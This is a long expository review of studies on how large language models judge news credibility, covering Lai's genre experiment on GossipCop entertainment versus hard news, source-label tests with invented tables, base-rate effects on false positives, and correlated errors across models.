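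Subtracting the starting figure removes any preference the model had for answer A itself. The researchers also showed each pair of tables in both orders and repeated the test with reworded prompts. Because the sources were invented, a model could not draw on any particular outlet's history. The test therefore isolates the model's assumptions about types of source, but it does not show whether those assumptions are correct.

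An auditor can run the same test on longer texts. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition the prompt named no source, and in the others it attributed the same statement to various people or AI models. The models mostly agreed with the statements and with one another when they saw no source, but their ratings shifted when the prompt named one.

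Swapping one source's name for another can mislead if the model reacts to something odd about one of the names. An auditor can reduce this risk by using markers of status that vary by degree, such as a newspaper's circulation or a user's follower count. If the model's belief in a claim rises with the marker, a quirk of one name is an unlikely cause. Circulation might still be a proxy for accuracy. To separate status from accuracy, an auditor could give two newspapers the same record of correct reports but different circulations.

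To show that a ranking came from people, an auditor needs to know how people rank the same sources. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because a model and a sensible reader could independently rank accurate outlets above inaccurate ones. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence. If people give too much credence to a famous but careless outlet and a model does the same, the model is more likely to have learned their ranking. The comparison can also count against inheritance. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested slightly favored women as sources, whereas earlier studies found that people gave men more credibility.

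Comparing the model with measured reliability is the hardest test. The auditor collects claims from each source or genre, finds out which were true, and works out how much weight the marker deserves. Any weight the model gives it beyond that is excess reliance. But the evidence about which claims were true must not depend on the sources' reputations. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this problem label bias in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Their example is a model that predicts future arrests. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same minor offense, the model will overstate the risk that Black people will offend. Similarly, if fact-checkers give an unconfirmed newspaper story the benefit of the doubt but mark an unconfirmed tabloid story false, a system that ranks the sources the same way could look accurate.

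### What different base rates do to false alarms

Even with perfect labels, a gap in false-positive rates does not prove bias. Suppose a judge reduces each story to a single number that measures how suspicious it looks. Real stories have scores from a normal distribution with mean 0, and fakes from one with mean 2. Both distributions have standard deviation 1 and are the same in both genres. The judge flags a story when the chance that it is fake exceeds one half. If $\pi$ is the base rate of fakes that the judge assumes, Bayes' rule tells it to flag every story whose score $x$ satisfies

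$$x > 1 + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Suppose 10 percent of hard news and 30 percent of entertainment news is fake. A judge that knows these rates will treat the same score differently in the two genres, because a suspicious-looking story is more likely to be fake where fakes are more common. The table shows the results for this approach and for two other ways of treating entertainment.

| Stories and policy | Flags scores above | Real stories flagged | Fakes missed | Errors per 1,000 stories |
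|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard news, correct rate of 10% | 2.10 | 1.8% | 53.9% | 70 |
| Entertainment, correct rate of 30% | 1.42 | 7.7% | 28.2% | 139 |
| Entertainment, wrongly assumes 50% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 159 |
| Entertainment, same cutoff as hard news | 2.10 | 1.8% | 53.9% | 174 |

The unprejudiced judge wrongly flags real entertainment stories more than four times as often as real hard news, a gap of about 6 points. If it mistakenly assumes that half of all entertainment stories are fake, the gap grows to 14 points. The extra 8 points are excess reliance on genre, while the original 6 arise because entertainment really does contain more fakes. An auditor who saw only the 14-point gap would therefore be wrong to call it all bias or to dismiss it all as a real difference in reliability.

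Forcing the false-positive rates to be equal also has a drawback. With the hard-news cutoff, the judge accepts entertainment stories with up to a 79 percent chance of being fake, and it makes more errors in total than the judge with the mistaken belief. Equal rates may still be the right policy if wrongly flagging a true story does much more harm than missing a fake, but then avoiding false flags should have the same priority for hard news.

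Researchers on algorithmic fairness have argued over this since at least 2016, when ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, had a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Its developers replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups, in the sense that the same share of the people it flagged went on to reoffend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an identity from Chouldechova that explains why both sides could be right:

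$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

$p$ is the base rate, FPR is the false-positive rate, FNR is the share of fakes the judge misses, and PPV is the share of flagged items that are fake. If PPV and FNR are the same in both genres, only the first factor, $p/(1-p)$, differs. It is 0.11 at a base rate of 10 percent and 0.43 at 30 percent, so the false-positive rate for entertainment must be almost four times as high. Unless the judge is perfect, improving it cannot remove this difference while PPV and FNR stay equal across genres.

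Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that unequal error rates are a poor sign of discrimination, because a higher rate can come from a harsher threshold or from a higher base rate. They prefer to estimate each case's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness. Neither argument justifies relying on genre alone when better evidence is available. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank's risk scores can be right on average for each neighborhood, yet lead it to turn away creditworthy residents because the scores ignore income and credit history. Similarly, if 30 percent of entertainment stories were fake, a judge that gave every such story a 30 percent chance of being fake would be right on average, but unfair to a careful reporter whose record it could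 have checked.

The excess 8 points could also come from a harsher standard for entertainment stories. Suppose a judge uses the true rate of 30 percent but flags these stories at a 30 percent chance of fakery instead of 50. Its cutoff is also 1.00, so it gives the same verdict on every story as the judge that wrongly assumes half are fake. No number of verdicts can show whether a judge is applying a harsher standard or making a wrong assumption about the rate.

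*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this problem in research on hiring. Identical resumes under different names can show that employers treat two groups differently, but not whether they dislike one group or have mistaken beliefs about it. In the paper's experiment, employers offered American workers less than Indian workers for a task at which both groups did equally well. The employers had wrongly expected the Americans to do much worse, though their offers alone looked like dislike. When the researchers told them how the groups had performed, they changed their offers in the direction that would correct the mistake.

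The same approach could work on a credibility system. An auditor could ask it to estimate what share of entertainment stories are fake, then supply the correct figure and see whether the false-positive rate falls from 15.9 percent toward 7.7 percent. If the rate doesn't fall, the system may be applying a harsher standard, or it may be bad at using stated figures, as Guo and colleagues found with two small models. To tell which, the auditor can give the same base rates for groups with neutral names, such as list A and list B.

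### What agreement and disagreement between models can show

Models tend to make the same mistakes, so if five models from five companies all doubt gossip, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

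Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on how much information is lost. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is roughly

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation. Nine judges came out at 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have failed on less than one. Some items are simply harder than others, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only about 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on this task.

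Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges make the same error:

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If two models each flag 20 percent of real entertainment stories independently, they will both flag 4 percent of them. With a correlation of 0.36, the figure is 9.8 percent, and at 0.26 it is still 8.2. Those correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found within and across model families, using one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity. In their data, pairing models from different families reduced shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent.

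When models make the same errors, shared training data is a plausible cause. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about 300 writing systems and found that their answers departed from the known frequencies of various features in almost the same directions, which the study attributes to training on text from the same web. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. It lists overlapping training data, similar methods of training on human feedback, and similar architectures as possible reasons. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adds that the test items may be faulty, which matters for audits. If a dataset labels a false celebrity story real, every competent model will call it false, and the models will seem to share a bias against it.

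Lai draws the opposite inference from disagreement. Only two of the four models showed a clear genre gap, and Lai argues that this variation is "not simply noise" but evidence that the models' assumptions about genre are contingent. The first claim is reasonable, because models can differ from one another consistently. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much between judge models as between runs of the same model.

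Two models can make the same assumptions about genre and still differ in the gap between how often they wrongly flag real entertainment stories and real hard news. Suppose two judges both assume, wrongly, that half of all entertainment stories are fake and, correctly, that 10 percent of hard news is. The weaker judge's mean scores for real and fake stories are 2 standard deviations apart, and its gap is 14 points. The stronger judge's means are 4 standard deviations apart, so it wrongly flags 2.3 percent of real entertainment stories and 0.5 percent of real hard news, a gap of less than 2 points. The two models without a gap in Lai's experiment flagged very few real stories of either kind. They may have been better at the task, the stories may have been in their training data, or they may rarely label any story fake.

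Testing fakes as well as real stories helps to separate these possibilities. In the normal model, the two error rates reveal both the distance $d$ between the means and the cutoff $c$ that the judge uses. Together they give the base rate that the judge acts on, if it flags at a 50 percent chance:

$$\pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,d(c-d/2)}}$$

For entertainment, the weaker judge has $d=2$ and $c=1$, and the stronger has $d=4$ and $c=2$. The formula gives 50 percent for both, so an auditor would find the same mistaken assumption in the judge whose gap had almost disappeared.

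## Entertainment news and hard news: the experiment behind the genre claim

The claim that language models judge a story less credible because of its genre rests mainly on one experiment, which Lai published in May 2026. All the articles came from GossipCop, a collection of entertainment stories that earlier researchers had sorted into real and fake. Using a single collection helps because, if the celebrity stories came from one dataset and the political stories from another, a gap in judged credibility could simply reflect how the two sets of researchers chose their articles.

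Lai used DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the four models that later judged the articles, to sort them by genre. Lai kept the articles it classed as entertainment gossip or hard news and dropped the other two categories, opinion and promotional pieces. To check the sorting, two people labeled 400 articles themselves, and their agreed labels matched DeepSeek's 93 percent of the time. The main comparison used 1,421 entertainment articles and 379 hard-news articles, all listed as real in the collection.

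Each model ran at temperature zero, was given only the text, and had to answer "real" or "fake". The table shows the share of real articles that each model labeled fake. The ratios are calculated from Lai's counts or, for Claude and Gemini, from the counts that fit the published rates.

| Model | Entertainment flagged | Hard news flagged | Gap in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
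| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 (6.8 to 13.4) | 2.4 (1.6 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 (4.9 to 12.7) | 1.7 (1.3 to 2.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 (−1.2 to 1.5) | 1.1 (0.4 to 3.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 (−0.8 to 1.2) | 1.2 (0.4 to 4.3) |

If genre made no difference, gaps as large as the first two would turn up in fewer than one in a thousand samples of articles. But the choice of model mattered more than genre. GPT-5.2 flagged real hard news about eight times as often as Claude flagged real gossip.

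Lai also reports that both affected models gave entertainment lower average credibility scores than hard news, 0.785 against 0.848 for GPT-5.2 and 0.940 against 0.951 for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek scores are hard to interpret. It labeled 17.5 percent of the entertainment articles fake, but even if every other article scored 1, the "fake" ones must have averaged about 0.66 for the overall mean to reach 0.940. DeepSeek's scores may reflect confidence in its own verdict, in which case the score gap adds little evidence beyond the labels.

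### How the articles came to count as real

The false-positive rates are accurate only if every "real" story was true, but nobody had checked these stories one by one. Gossip Cop, the website the dataset is named after, rated celebrity stories from 0 for pure fiction to 10 for fact. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) explain in *FakeNewsNet* that almost 90 percent of the site's stories scored below 5, since it existed mainly to expose false ones. They used these low-scoring stories as the fake items and had to find true stories elsewhere. They chose E! Online, which they call a "well-known trusted media website", and counted every article from it as real. They kept this rule in the later journal version, which Lai cites.

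So the "real" label reflects an outlet's reputation. This is a problem for an experiment about whether models mistake reputation for truth, because reputation also stands in for truth in the answer key.

Mislabeled gossip probably does not explain the whole gap, though. Suppose all the hard news was true, and DeepSeek treated true stories alike in both genres. To produce the 17.5 percent rate, at least 11 percent of the "real" entertainment articles would have to be false, even if DeepSeek caught every one. When Lai gave it 347 fake entertainment articles, it identified only 51.3 percent of them. At that detection rate, about 23 percent of the supposedly real articles would have to be false, which would be a very high rate for an outlet the researchers chose because people trusted it. If 5 percent were false, mislabeling would account for about two of the ten points.

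The rule also has an advantage if both groups came from E! Online, because a model's opinion of that outlet then cannot explain why it treated the groups differently. But the released collection may include other outlets. *Words are the Window to the Soul* (2020), which used the same data, describes its entertainment stories as coming from different sources. Lai does not report an analysis by publisher, which would settle the question.

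Some of the fake items are mislabeled. Gossip Cop did not link to the stories it debunked, so Shu and colleagues turned its headlines into search queries and retrieved what looked like the original. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, found cases where the retrieved article did not fit its label. One article listed as unreliable quoted celebrities' tweets of support after a terror attack in New York. These mismatches do not affect the false-positive rates, which come only from real articles, but they make the 51.3 percent figure less certain.

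Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple model on the headlines to see which words predicted whether a story was labeled reliable or unreliable. The words most typical of unreliable stories were mostly celebrity names, including "Brad", "Pitt" and "Jenner", while "season" and "awards" predicted reliable ones. The researchers attribute this to the fact-checkers' choice of stories, since debunkers target sensational headlines about famous people. A language model trained on this dataset could have learned to connect celebrity names with the word "fake" from misinformation research, even without learning journalists' disdain for entertainment news.

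### Rewriting gossip in the style of hard news

Lai next tested whether tone explained the gap. DeepSeek rewrote 50 real entertainment articles in a plainer, hard-news style while keeping the main facts. All four models then judged both versions.

DeepSeek flagged five articles before the rewrite and five after, though it cleared three of the original five and flagged three new ones. GPT-5.2 went from 11 flagged articles to 16, clearing two and flagging seven new ones. Claude went from one to two, and Gemini from none to one.

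Lai concludes that style alone does not explain the false positives. That is a fair reading of GPT-5.2's results, because its count rose after the rewriting, when it should have fallen to about six if style were the only cause. The increase itself could be chance, since a split at least as uneven as seven to two would happen about 18 percent of the time if rewriting made no difference.

The test could show almost no improvement for DeepSeek, because the model happened to flag only five of the 50 sampled originals (10 percent), against 17.5 percent in the full set. At its hard-news rate it would have flagged about four, so removing the genre gap entirely would have lowered the count by only about one article.

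Besides changing the tone, the rewriting cut the average article from 231 words to 139 and, on Lai's measure, removed about half the named people, places and organizations. A reviewer who read ten of the rewrites judged that nine kept the key facts, but a name or a quoted spokesperson can make a story believable without being a key fact. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, found that longer texts were generally easier to assess than claims of a sentence or two, because they supply more context. Cutting 40 percent of an article could therefore cancel out any benefit from a more sober style.

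Having a language model do the rewriting adds another complication, since Lai cites earlier work in which fake-news detectors wrongly flagged real stories after a model had paraphrased them. The new style may also not suit the subject. A report on a celebrity couple's holiday might seem stranger in the voice of a court reporter, much as Guan found that the spiritual leader's credibility dropped sharply when he used the vocabulary of physics. A better test would compare each original with two rewrites of equal length, one in each style, with the same names and quotations in both.

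### The reasons the models gave

To find out why the models made these errors, Lai read the one-sentence rationales for 85 false positives on entertainment stories, 60 from DeepSeek and 25 from GPT-5.2. The two main patterns were distrust of claims about people's private lives and distrust of the entertainment genre.

| Reason in the rationale | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
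| Private life treated as uncheckable | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Distrust of entertainment journalism | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| Both | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Other or unclear | 19 | 10 | 29 |

Only distrust of the genre directly supports the claim that the model ranks genres, and it appears in 27 of the 85 cases. Treating private life as uncheckable is a different mistake, usually made with stories about romances, family quarrels, injuries or illness. The model took the lack of public records as a sign that these stories were fabricated, but Lai points out that reporters often do have evidence for them from interviews, representatives or court filings. Doubting whatever is hard to check can produce a gap between genres even if the model doesn't rank them.

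One case does look like distrust of the subject. GPT-5.2 called a report on legal filings involving the Kardashian family fake both before and after DeepSeek rewrote it in a neutral style, though court filings are among the easiest celebrity news to check. Lai treats an unchanged verdict after rewriting as a sign of distrust in the genre, but a model that found the claim itself, or some detail in it, implausible would give the same verdict both times.

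The counts are rough. A single analyst assigned the categories after a keyword search suggested them, and Lai describes the sample as a convenience sample that cannot show how common each pattern is. The rationales also came after the labels, so they may not be the real reasons for them. The biggest gap is that nobody coded the hard-news errors. If GPT-5.2 also called the 46 hard-news articles it flagged "unverifiable", its use of that reason would be evidence about the model in general, not about how it treats genre.

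### What differs besides genre

"Hard news" is an unusual category in a collection of celebrity stories. Lai's examples of it are the Oscars' new rules for avoiding another envelope mix-up, a toxicology report on the musician Prince, and an arrest warrant for the actor Rose McGowan. The entertainment examples include Katy Perry and Orlando Bloom vacationing in the Maldives, and Prince Harry and Meghan Markle planning to spend the night before their wedding apart. The main difference is that each hard news story comes from an institution, while the entertainment stories come from someone who saw the couple in the Maldives or heard about the wedding plans.

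This makes the comparison cleaner, because a dislike of celebrities would affect both groups, but the quality of the evidence still changes with the genre. A careful reader with no opinion of entertainment journalism would still find a toxicology report easier to believe than a sighting on a beach. The categories overlap enough to test whether genre or evidence explains the gap. The entertainment group includes a story about Brooke Burke filing for divorce, which is a legal event much like an arrest warrant. If models flagged court-based gossip as rarely as court-based hard news, the evidence would explain the gap. Lai's articles would allow that comparison, but the paper does not include it.

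The sorting step may also have created some of the gap. The prompt that DeepSeek used to assign genres describes hard news as having a "factual, neutral tone" and entertainment gossip as "exaggerated, emotionally vivid, hyperbolic". Articles that seemed exaggerated were therefore more likely to be sorted as entertainment, and exaggeration is a sensible reason to doubt a story. GPT-5.2 took no part in the sorting and still showed a gap, so the gap is not just a result of DeepSeek judging articles it had sorted itself. But tone could still explain some of GPT-5.2's gap, because DeepSeek had formed the groups partly by how exaggerated the articles sounded.

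Memorization could also affect the verdicts. The articles date from 2018 or earlier, and *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists the collection among the datasets that modern models have probably seen in training. A model may recognize a story and recall that it was true. That would help most with widely covered events, such as Prince's death, and least with minor items, such as a couple's vacation, so uneven memory could look like a bias against gossip. Xu and colleagues test for memorization by replacing the names in a story with invented ones and checking whether the verdict changes. This test would need care with celebrity news, because there is good reason to doubt a breathless report about an unknown person's divorce.

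Finally, the prompt gave the models no way to say they could not tell. Thibault and colleagues had experts examine short claims from 29 misinformation datasets, and at least half proved impossible to assess without a search. Full articles are easier to assess, but a reader still cannot confirm from the text alone that an unnamed friend exists. Models often use a third option when they have one. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of the claims when it had no outside information. Xu and colleagues gave 22 models claims about world news, along with only the evidence available on a given date. Human reviewers judged 84 percent of the claims undecidable three days before the event made headlines, and the more capable models classified many of these as ambiguous.

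Under Lai's prompt, a model that leans toward "fake" when unsure will flag more stories in the group with weaker evidence. The harm to true gossip is just as real, because many moderation systems also have to either keep or remove a post. But the cause would be a bad rule for handling uncertainty, and adding an "unclear" option might remove much of the gap.

### Verdicts that changed on a second run

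Before testing a different prompt, Lai reran the original one at the same temperature on the 249 entertainment articles that DeepSeek had flagged. This time DeepSeek called 94 of them (37.8 percent) real.

That doesn't overturn the main result. Lai reran only flagged articles, so verdicts could switch only from "fake" to "real". If the two sessions were otherwise alike, rerunning the 1,172 articles that DeepSeek had passed should have switched about as many to "fake". It would take 8 percent of them to balance the 94 that switched to "real". The overall false-positive rate would then stay near 17.5 percent, though some of the flagged articles would be different. If instead almost none of the passed articles would have switched, because the service had changed between sessions, the rate would fall to about 11 percent. We can't tell which is the case, and Lai didn't rerun the hard-news errors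 either.

This instability hurts individual writers more than the comparison, because the intervals in the first table already allow for a single noisy verdict per article. But an editor whose true story DeepSeek has flagged would have a better than one-in-three chance of clearing it by resubmitting it.

Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, show how to distinguish unstable verdicts from verdicts that shift consistently in one direction. They took 8,243 short political statements and changed only the speaker's job title, for example from "Congressman" to "Congresswoman", then ran six models five times each. Llama-3.2 3B, the least stable, changed its verdict on 23.6 percent of statements between the male and female versions. Some of those changes would have happened anyway because the models ran with their usual randomness, and most of them canceled out. Even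 among the three models most skeptical of men, error rates for the two versions differed by at most 2.8 points. A ten-point gap between genres is large by comparison, although the genre comparison also uses different stories. Repeating Lai's experiment five times on all 1,800 articles would show how much of each model's behavior is stable.

### Why two models showed no gap

Lai's argument that the models' assumptions about genre are contingent starts from a real difference between DeepSeek and Claude. The two models judged the same articles, but one showed a gap of ten points and the other a gap of 0.2.

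The meaning of the difference is less clear because Claude and Gemini made so few errors. Claude wrongly flagged about 21 entertainment articles and five hard-news articles, and Gemini about 14 and three. With counts that small, the ratios in the first table have very wide intervals. The data are consistent with Claude flagging true gossip three times as often as true hard news, or less than half as often. DeepSeek's ratio of 2.4 falls inside both models' intervals. The results show that these two models rarely flagged real entertainment stories in this test, which is what a platform would care about most, but they don't establish that the models treat the two genres as equally believable.

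An auditor would also need the models' results on fake stories to tell whether skill or memory explains their performance, or whether they are reluctant to flag anything. Lai reports those results only for DeepSeek, and only for entertainment news.

DeepSeek flagged 17.5 percent of real entertainment articles and 51.3 percent of fake ones. Under the normal model used earlier to separate skill from assumptions, those rates are consistent with an assumption that about 39 percent of entertainment stories are fake. In the full GossipCop collection, 24 percent are. If DeepSeek were equally good at telling real from fake hard news, its 7.4 percent false-positive rate there would imply an assumed share of about 28 percent. The difference between 39 and 28 percent is closer to what critics mean by a genre hierarchy than the raw gap in false-positive rates is, but the 28 percent figure depends on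 a guess about DeepSeek's skill with hard news.

DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 flagged 135 of the same entertainment articles, whereas independent judges with their error rates would have shared about 52. Lai stresses that the overlap is only partial, since each model also flagged many articles that the other passed. Both observations are compatible with a shared distrust of gossip, but also with a core of articles that are mislabeled, garbled or poorly sourced. Reading those 135 articles and checking whether they were true would take little work and is probably the most useful next step with the existing data.

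### Other comparisons between genres

No one seems to have published a direct replication of Lai's comparison yet, or a similar test of tabloids, local news or personal testimony. The nearest evidence comes from work with other aims, and it does not consistently support a single ranking.

Entertainment seems to be hard for detectors in general. *ZoFia* (2025) describes a fact-checking system that runs on DeepSeek-V3 and can search the web. Its accuracy was 91.5 percent on PolitiFact, the political half of the same repository, and 79.0 percent on GossipCop. Two older detectors that do not use large language models also did much worse on the celebrity stories, so the difficulty is not limited to models trained on a great deal of human writing about journalism. Search might have helped more in ordinary use, because the researchers avoided giving away the answers by blocking everything published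 from the day of each story onward, including the confirmations and denials that usually settle a rumor. The accuracy figures also combine true stories judged false with false stories judged true, so they cannot show how often the system rejected true gossip.

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages, and compared claims worded as facts with claims worded as opinions. All five misclassified the factual-sounding claims more often, whereas a simple hierarchy with sober factual statements at the top would predict more errors on the opinions. But as with *ZoFia*, the errors include both believing false claims and rejecting true ones. If the extra errors came from believing false claims, the result would fit a hierarchy rather well, because a model persuaded by a factual tone would make that mistake. GPT-4o,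 the most accurate of the five, declined to classify 43 percent of the claims, which is another sign of how much Lai's forced choice may matter.

The share of fake items in a dataset is a poor guide to how often a genre's stories are false. In Weibo21, a collection of Chinese social media posts, that share runs from 27.4 percent for finance to 76.1 percent for disasters, according to *Where Detectors Fail* (2026). Disasters are hard news by most definitions. These shares partly reflect which posts the collectors gathered, but a detector trained on the dataset could learn to doubt disaster stories more than finance stories.

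Some developers deliberately use genre as a credibility signal. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that classifies articles as objective reporting, opinion or satire and shows the user the result. Genre can be legitimate evidence, because satire is invented by design and a reader who misses the joke will believe something false. But the tool's classifier is unreliable. It averaged 49.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives the three genres equal weight, so it could easily mislabel a serious article. The user can at least see the label and disagree with it, which a bare verdict of "fake" does not allow.

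## The same information under different source names

An experimenter can change the source's name on a text and keep every other word the same. Schuster and colleagues did this with invented sources and invented facts. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) put the names of real news outlets, journals and shops on equivalent items. Germani and Spitale told models that the author of an opinion was Chinese, American or French, or was another model. The labels changed the models' choices in all three experiments. This establishes the first premise for source labels, but not for genre.

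### Conflicting facts from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues started with 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, each described by a table of facts. They changed one value at a time to produce 7,440 pairs of tables that disagree about a single fact. In one pair, Sarah Kim was born on October 15, 1986 in the first table and on August 14, 1987 in the second. When the tables had no sources, the 13 models chose the altered values 48.7 to 53.6 percent of the time, so neither version was noticeably more plausible.

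The researchers then put a source above each table, such as "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" or the username "@GrantedMortal7505". They measure source preference as the resulting change in the probability of an answer, averaged over all pairs. Suppose a model gives 1986 a 55 percent chance without sources. If that rises to 70 percent when the registry is named above the table with 1986 and a social media user above the one with 1987, the preference for the registry on this pair is 15 percentage points.

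Every model preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models overall preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

The score of 0.74 for agreement between the models is Kendall's $W$, which adds up the ranks that each source type received:

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of models (13), $n$ is the number of source types (4), and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between the rank totals and their average. If all the models agreed, the totals would be 13, 26, 39 and 52, so $S$ would be 845 and $W$ would be 1. A $W$ of 0.74 means that the average correlation between two models' rankings is about 0.72.

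That is high, but with only four source types, $W$ can be high even when the models disagree about part of the order. If every model ranked both institutions above both kinds of individual and ordered each pair at random, $W$ would be about 0.8. The score therefore shows that the models agreed on ranking institutions above individuals, but not that they agreed on ranking government above newspapers. To find the finer order, the researchers treated each model's ranking as a ballot and combined them by single transferable vote. They got the same order with all four versions of the prompt, which supports the second premise.

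The order of sources can be stable even when some preferences are small. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, the preference for a government agency was 29.6 points over no source but only 3.4 points over a social media user.

When the researchers added the answer "Can't be answered", 11 of the 13 models still ranked the sources as before, so forcing the models to choose did not create the order. Nine models gave the new answer an average probability below 13 percent, even though nothing in the tables could settle the conflict. The other four gave it between 40 and 56 percent.

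### Popularity, gender and age

All 13 models leaned toward newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers. To test whether the models were just favoring the larger number, Schuster and colleagues repeated the newspaper test with "circulation" replaced by "Article ID". The preference disappeared, so the models were responding to popularity.

Khan and colleagues found less consistency when they hid the names of real news outlets and showed their follower counts instead. Some models preferred outlets with more followers, and others preferred those with fewer. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favor fewer followers when ranking two outlets, but more followers when choosing between two articles. Models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the year it was founded or the number of years since. The only credential they treated consistently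 was the h5-index of journals and conferences, the largest number $h$ such that $h$ papers from the past five years have at least $h$ citations each.

Personal characteristics mattered much less than the type of source. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested slightly favored women, older people and people with academic titles. Only two of the 13 preferred people aged 18 to 25 over those aged 65 to 80. The models' preference for titles matches earlier findings in people, but their preference for women does not, and the human results on age are mixed. The models therefore did not simply copy human prejudices about who is believable.

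*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) also found that, across 11 models, cues about a person's authority changed more decisions on average than demographic cues did (5.8 percent against 2.2 percent). Authority cues changed 22.6 percent of decisions in finance, where the cue was an analyst's credentials, but almost none in education or criminal justice.

### How repetition reverses the order

The models preferred institutions only when each side stated its answer once. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users and varied how the users' answer appeared. The table shows the average change in the models' preferences under each arrangement, compared with one user against one agency.

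| How the rival answer appeared | Copies of the table | Users named | Average shift in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One table naming two users | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from one user | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |
| Two identical tables from different users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |

The models stayed with the agency when the users' table appeared once, but all 13 sided with the users when it appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same person.

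A second user's report added only about 4 to 6 points, while a second copy of the first user's report added 28 to 30. This is roughly the opposite of how evidence should work. If two users report independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, the second report raises the multiplier on the odds from 2.3 to 5.4, and a copy of the first report should leave it at 2.3.

In a system that retrieves web pages, a claim that one person posts twice could therefore outweigh an official record. Telling the models to ignore repetition was usually not enough. Additional training worked better. It cut the effect of repetition in Gemma-3-4B by almost 80 percent and also worked on types of source not in the training examples.

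Newer models differ in how much the independence of evidence affects their choices. In the scenarios Zhang and colleagues used, changing whether reports rested on independent evidence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one.

### Real outlets, journals and shops

Khan and colleagues tested 12 models from six providers, most of them fairly small. They asked the models to choose an article to publish, a paper for a university reading list or a product to buy. For the papers, they had ChatGPT rewrite the same title and abstract in two ways, then attached a different journal or conference to each version. The two product listings had the same price and description and differed only in the shop.

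The shop or journal that models preferred depended on the subject. They chose the version attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine 96 percent of the time for medical papers, but only 19 percent for computer vision papers. They preferred BestBuy, an electronics retailer, in 97 percent of comparisons for electronics and 51 percent for groceries. The models seem to roughly match sources to their areas of expertise, which is how a reader should use a journal's name. A fixed ranking by fame would not produce these swings.

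The models' preferences did not always match the venues' expertise. PNAS and Nature Human Behaviour, which publish work from many fields, ranked high whatever the topic. For papers on computational linguistics, models also preferred Symmetry, a physics and mathematics journal, to a specialist conference on machine translation. The researchers suggest that the models may have been responding to prestige, or may have lacked information about some of the venues.

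Expertise may also explain part of the order that Schuster and colleagues found. They matched each government agency to the kind of thing it described, so a civil registry was the source for the date of birth of a person such as Sarah Kim. The individuals were identified only by name, with no stated reason to know that date. A model could prefer the registry because registries keep such records. Replacing the stranger with Kim's mother, or asking about something a registry seldom records, such as hair color, would help to separate expertise from rank. The researchers accept that the order can change with the topic, and cite an early study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

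The form of a source's name also affected the models' preferences. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53 percent when given the organization's X handle, though the organization was equally reliable in both cases. An impostor could exploit this weakness, because a model might prefer a convincing fake name to a real but unfamiliar handle.

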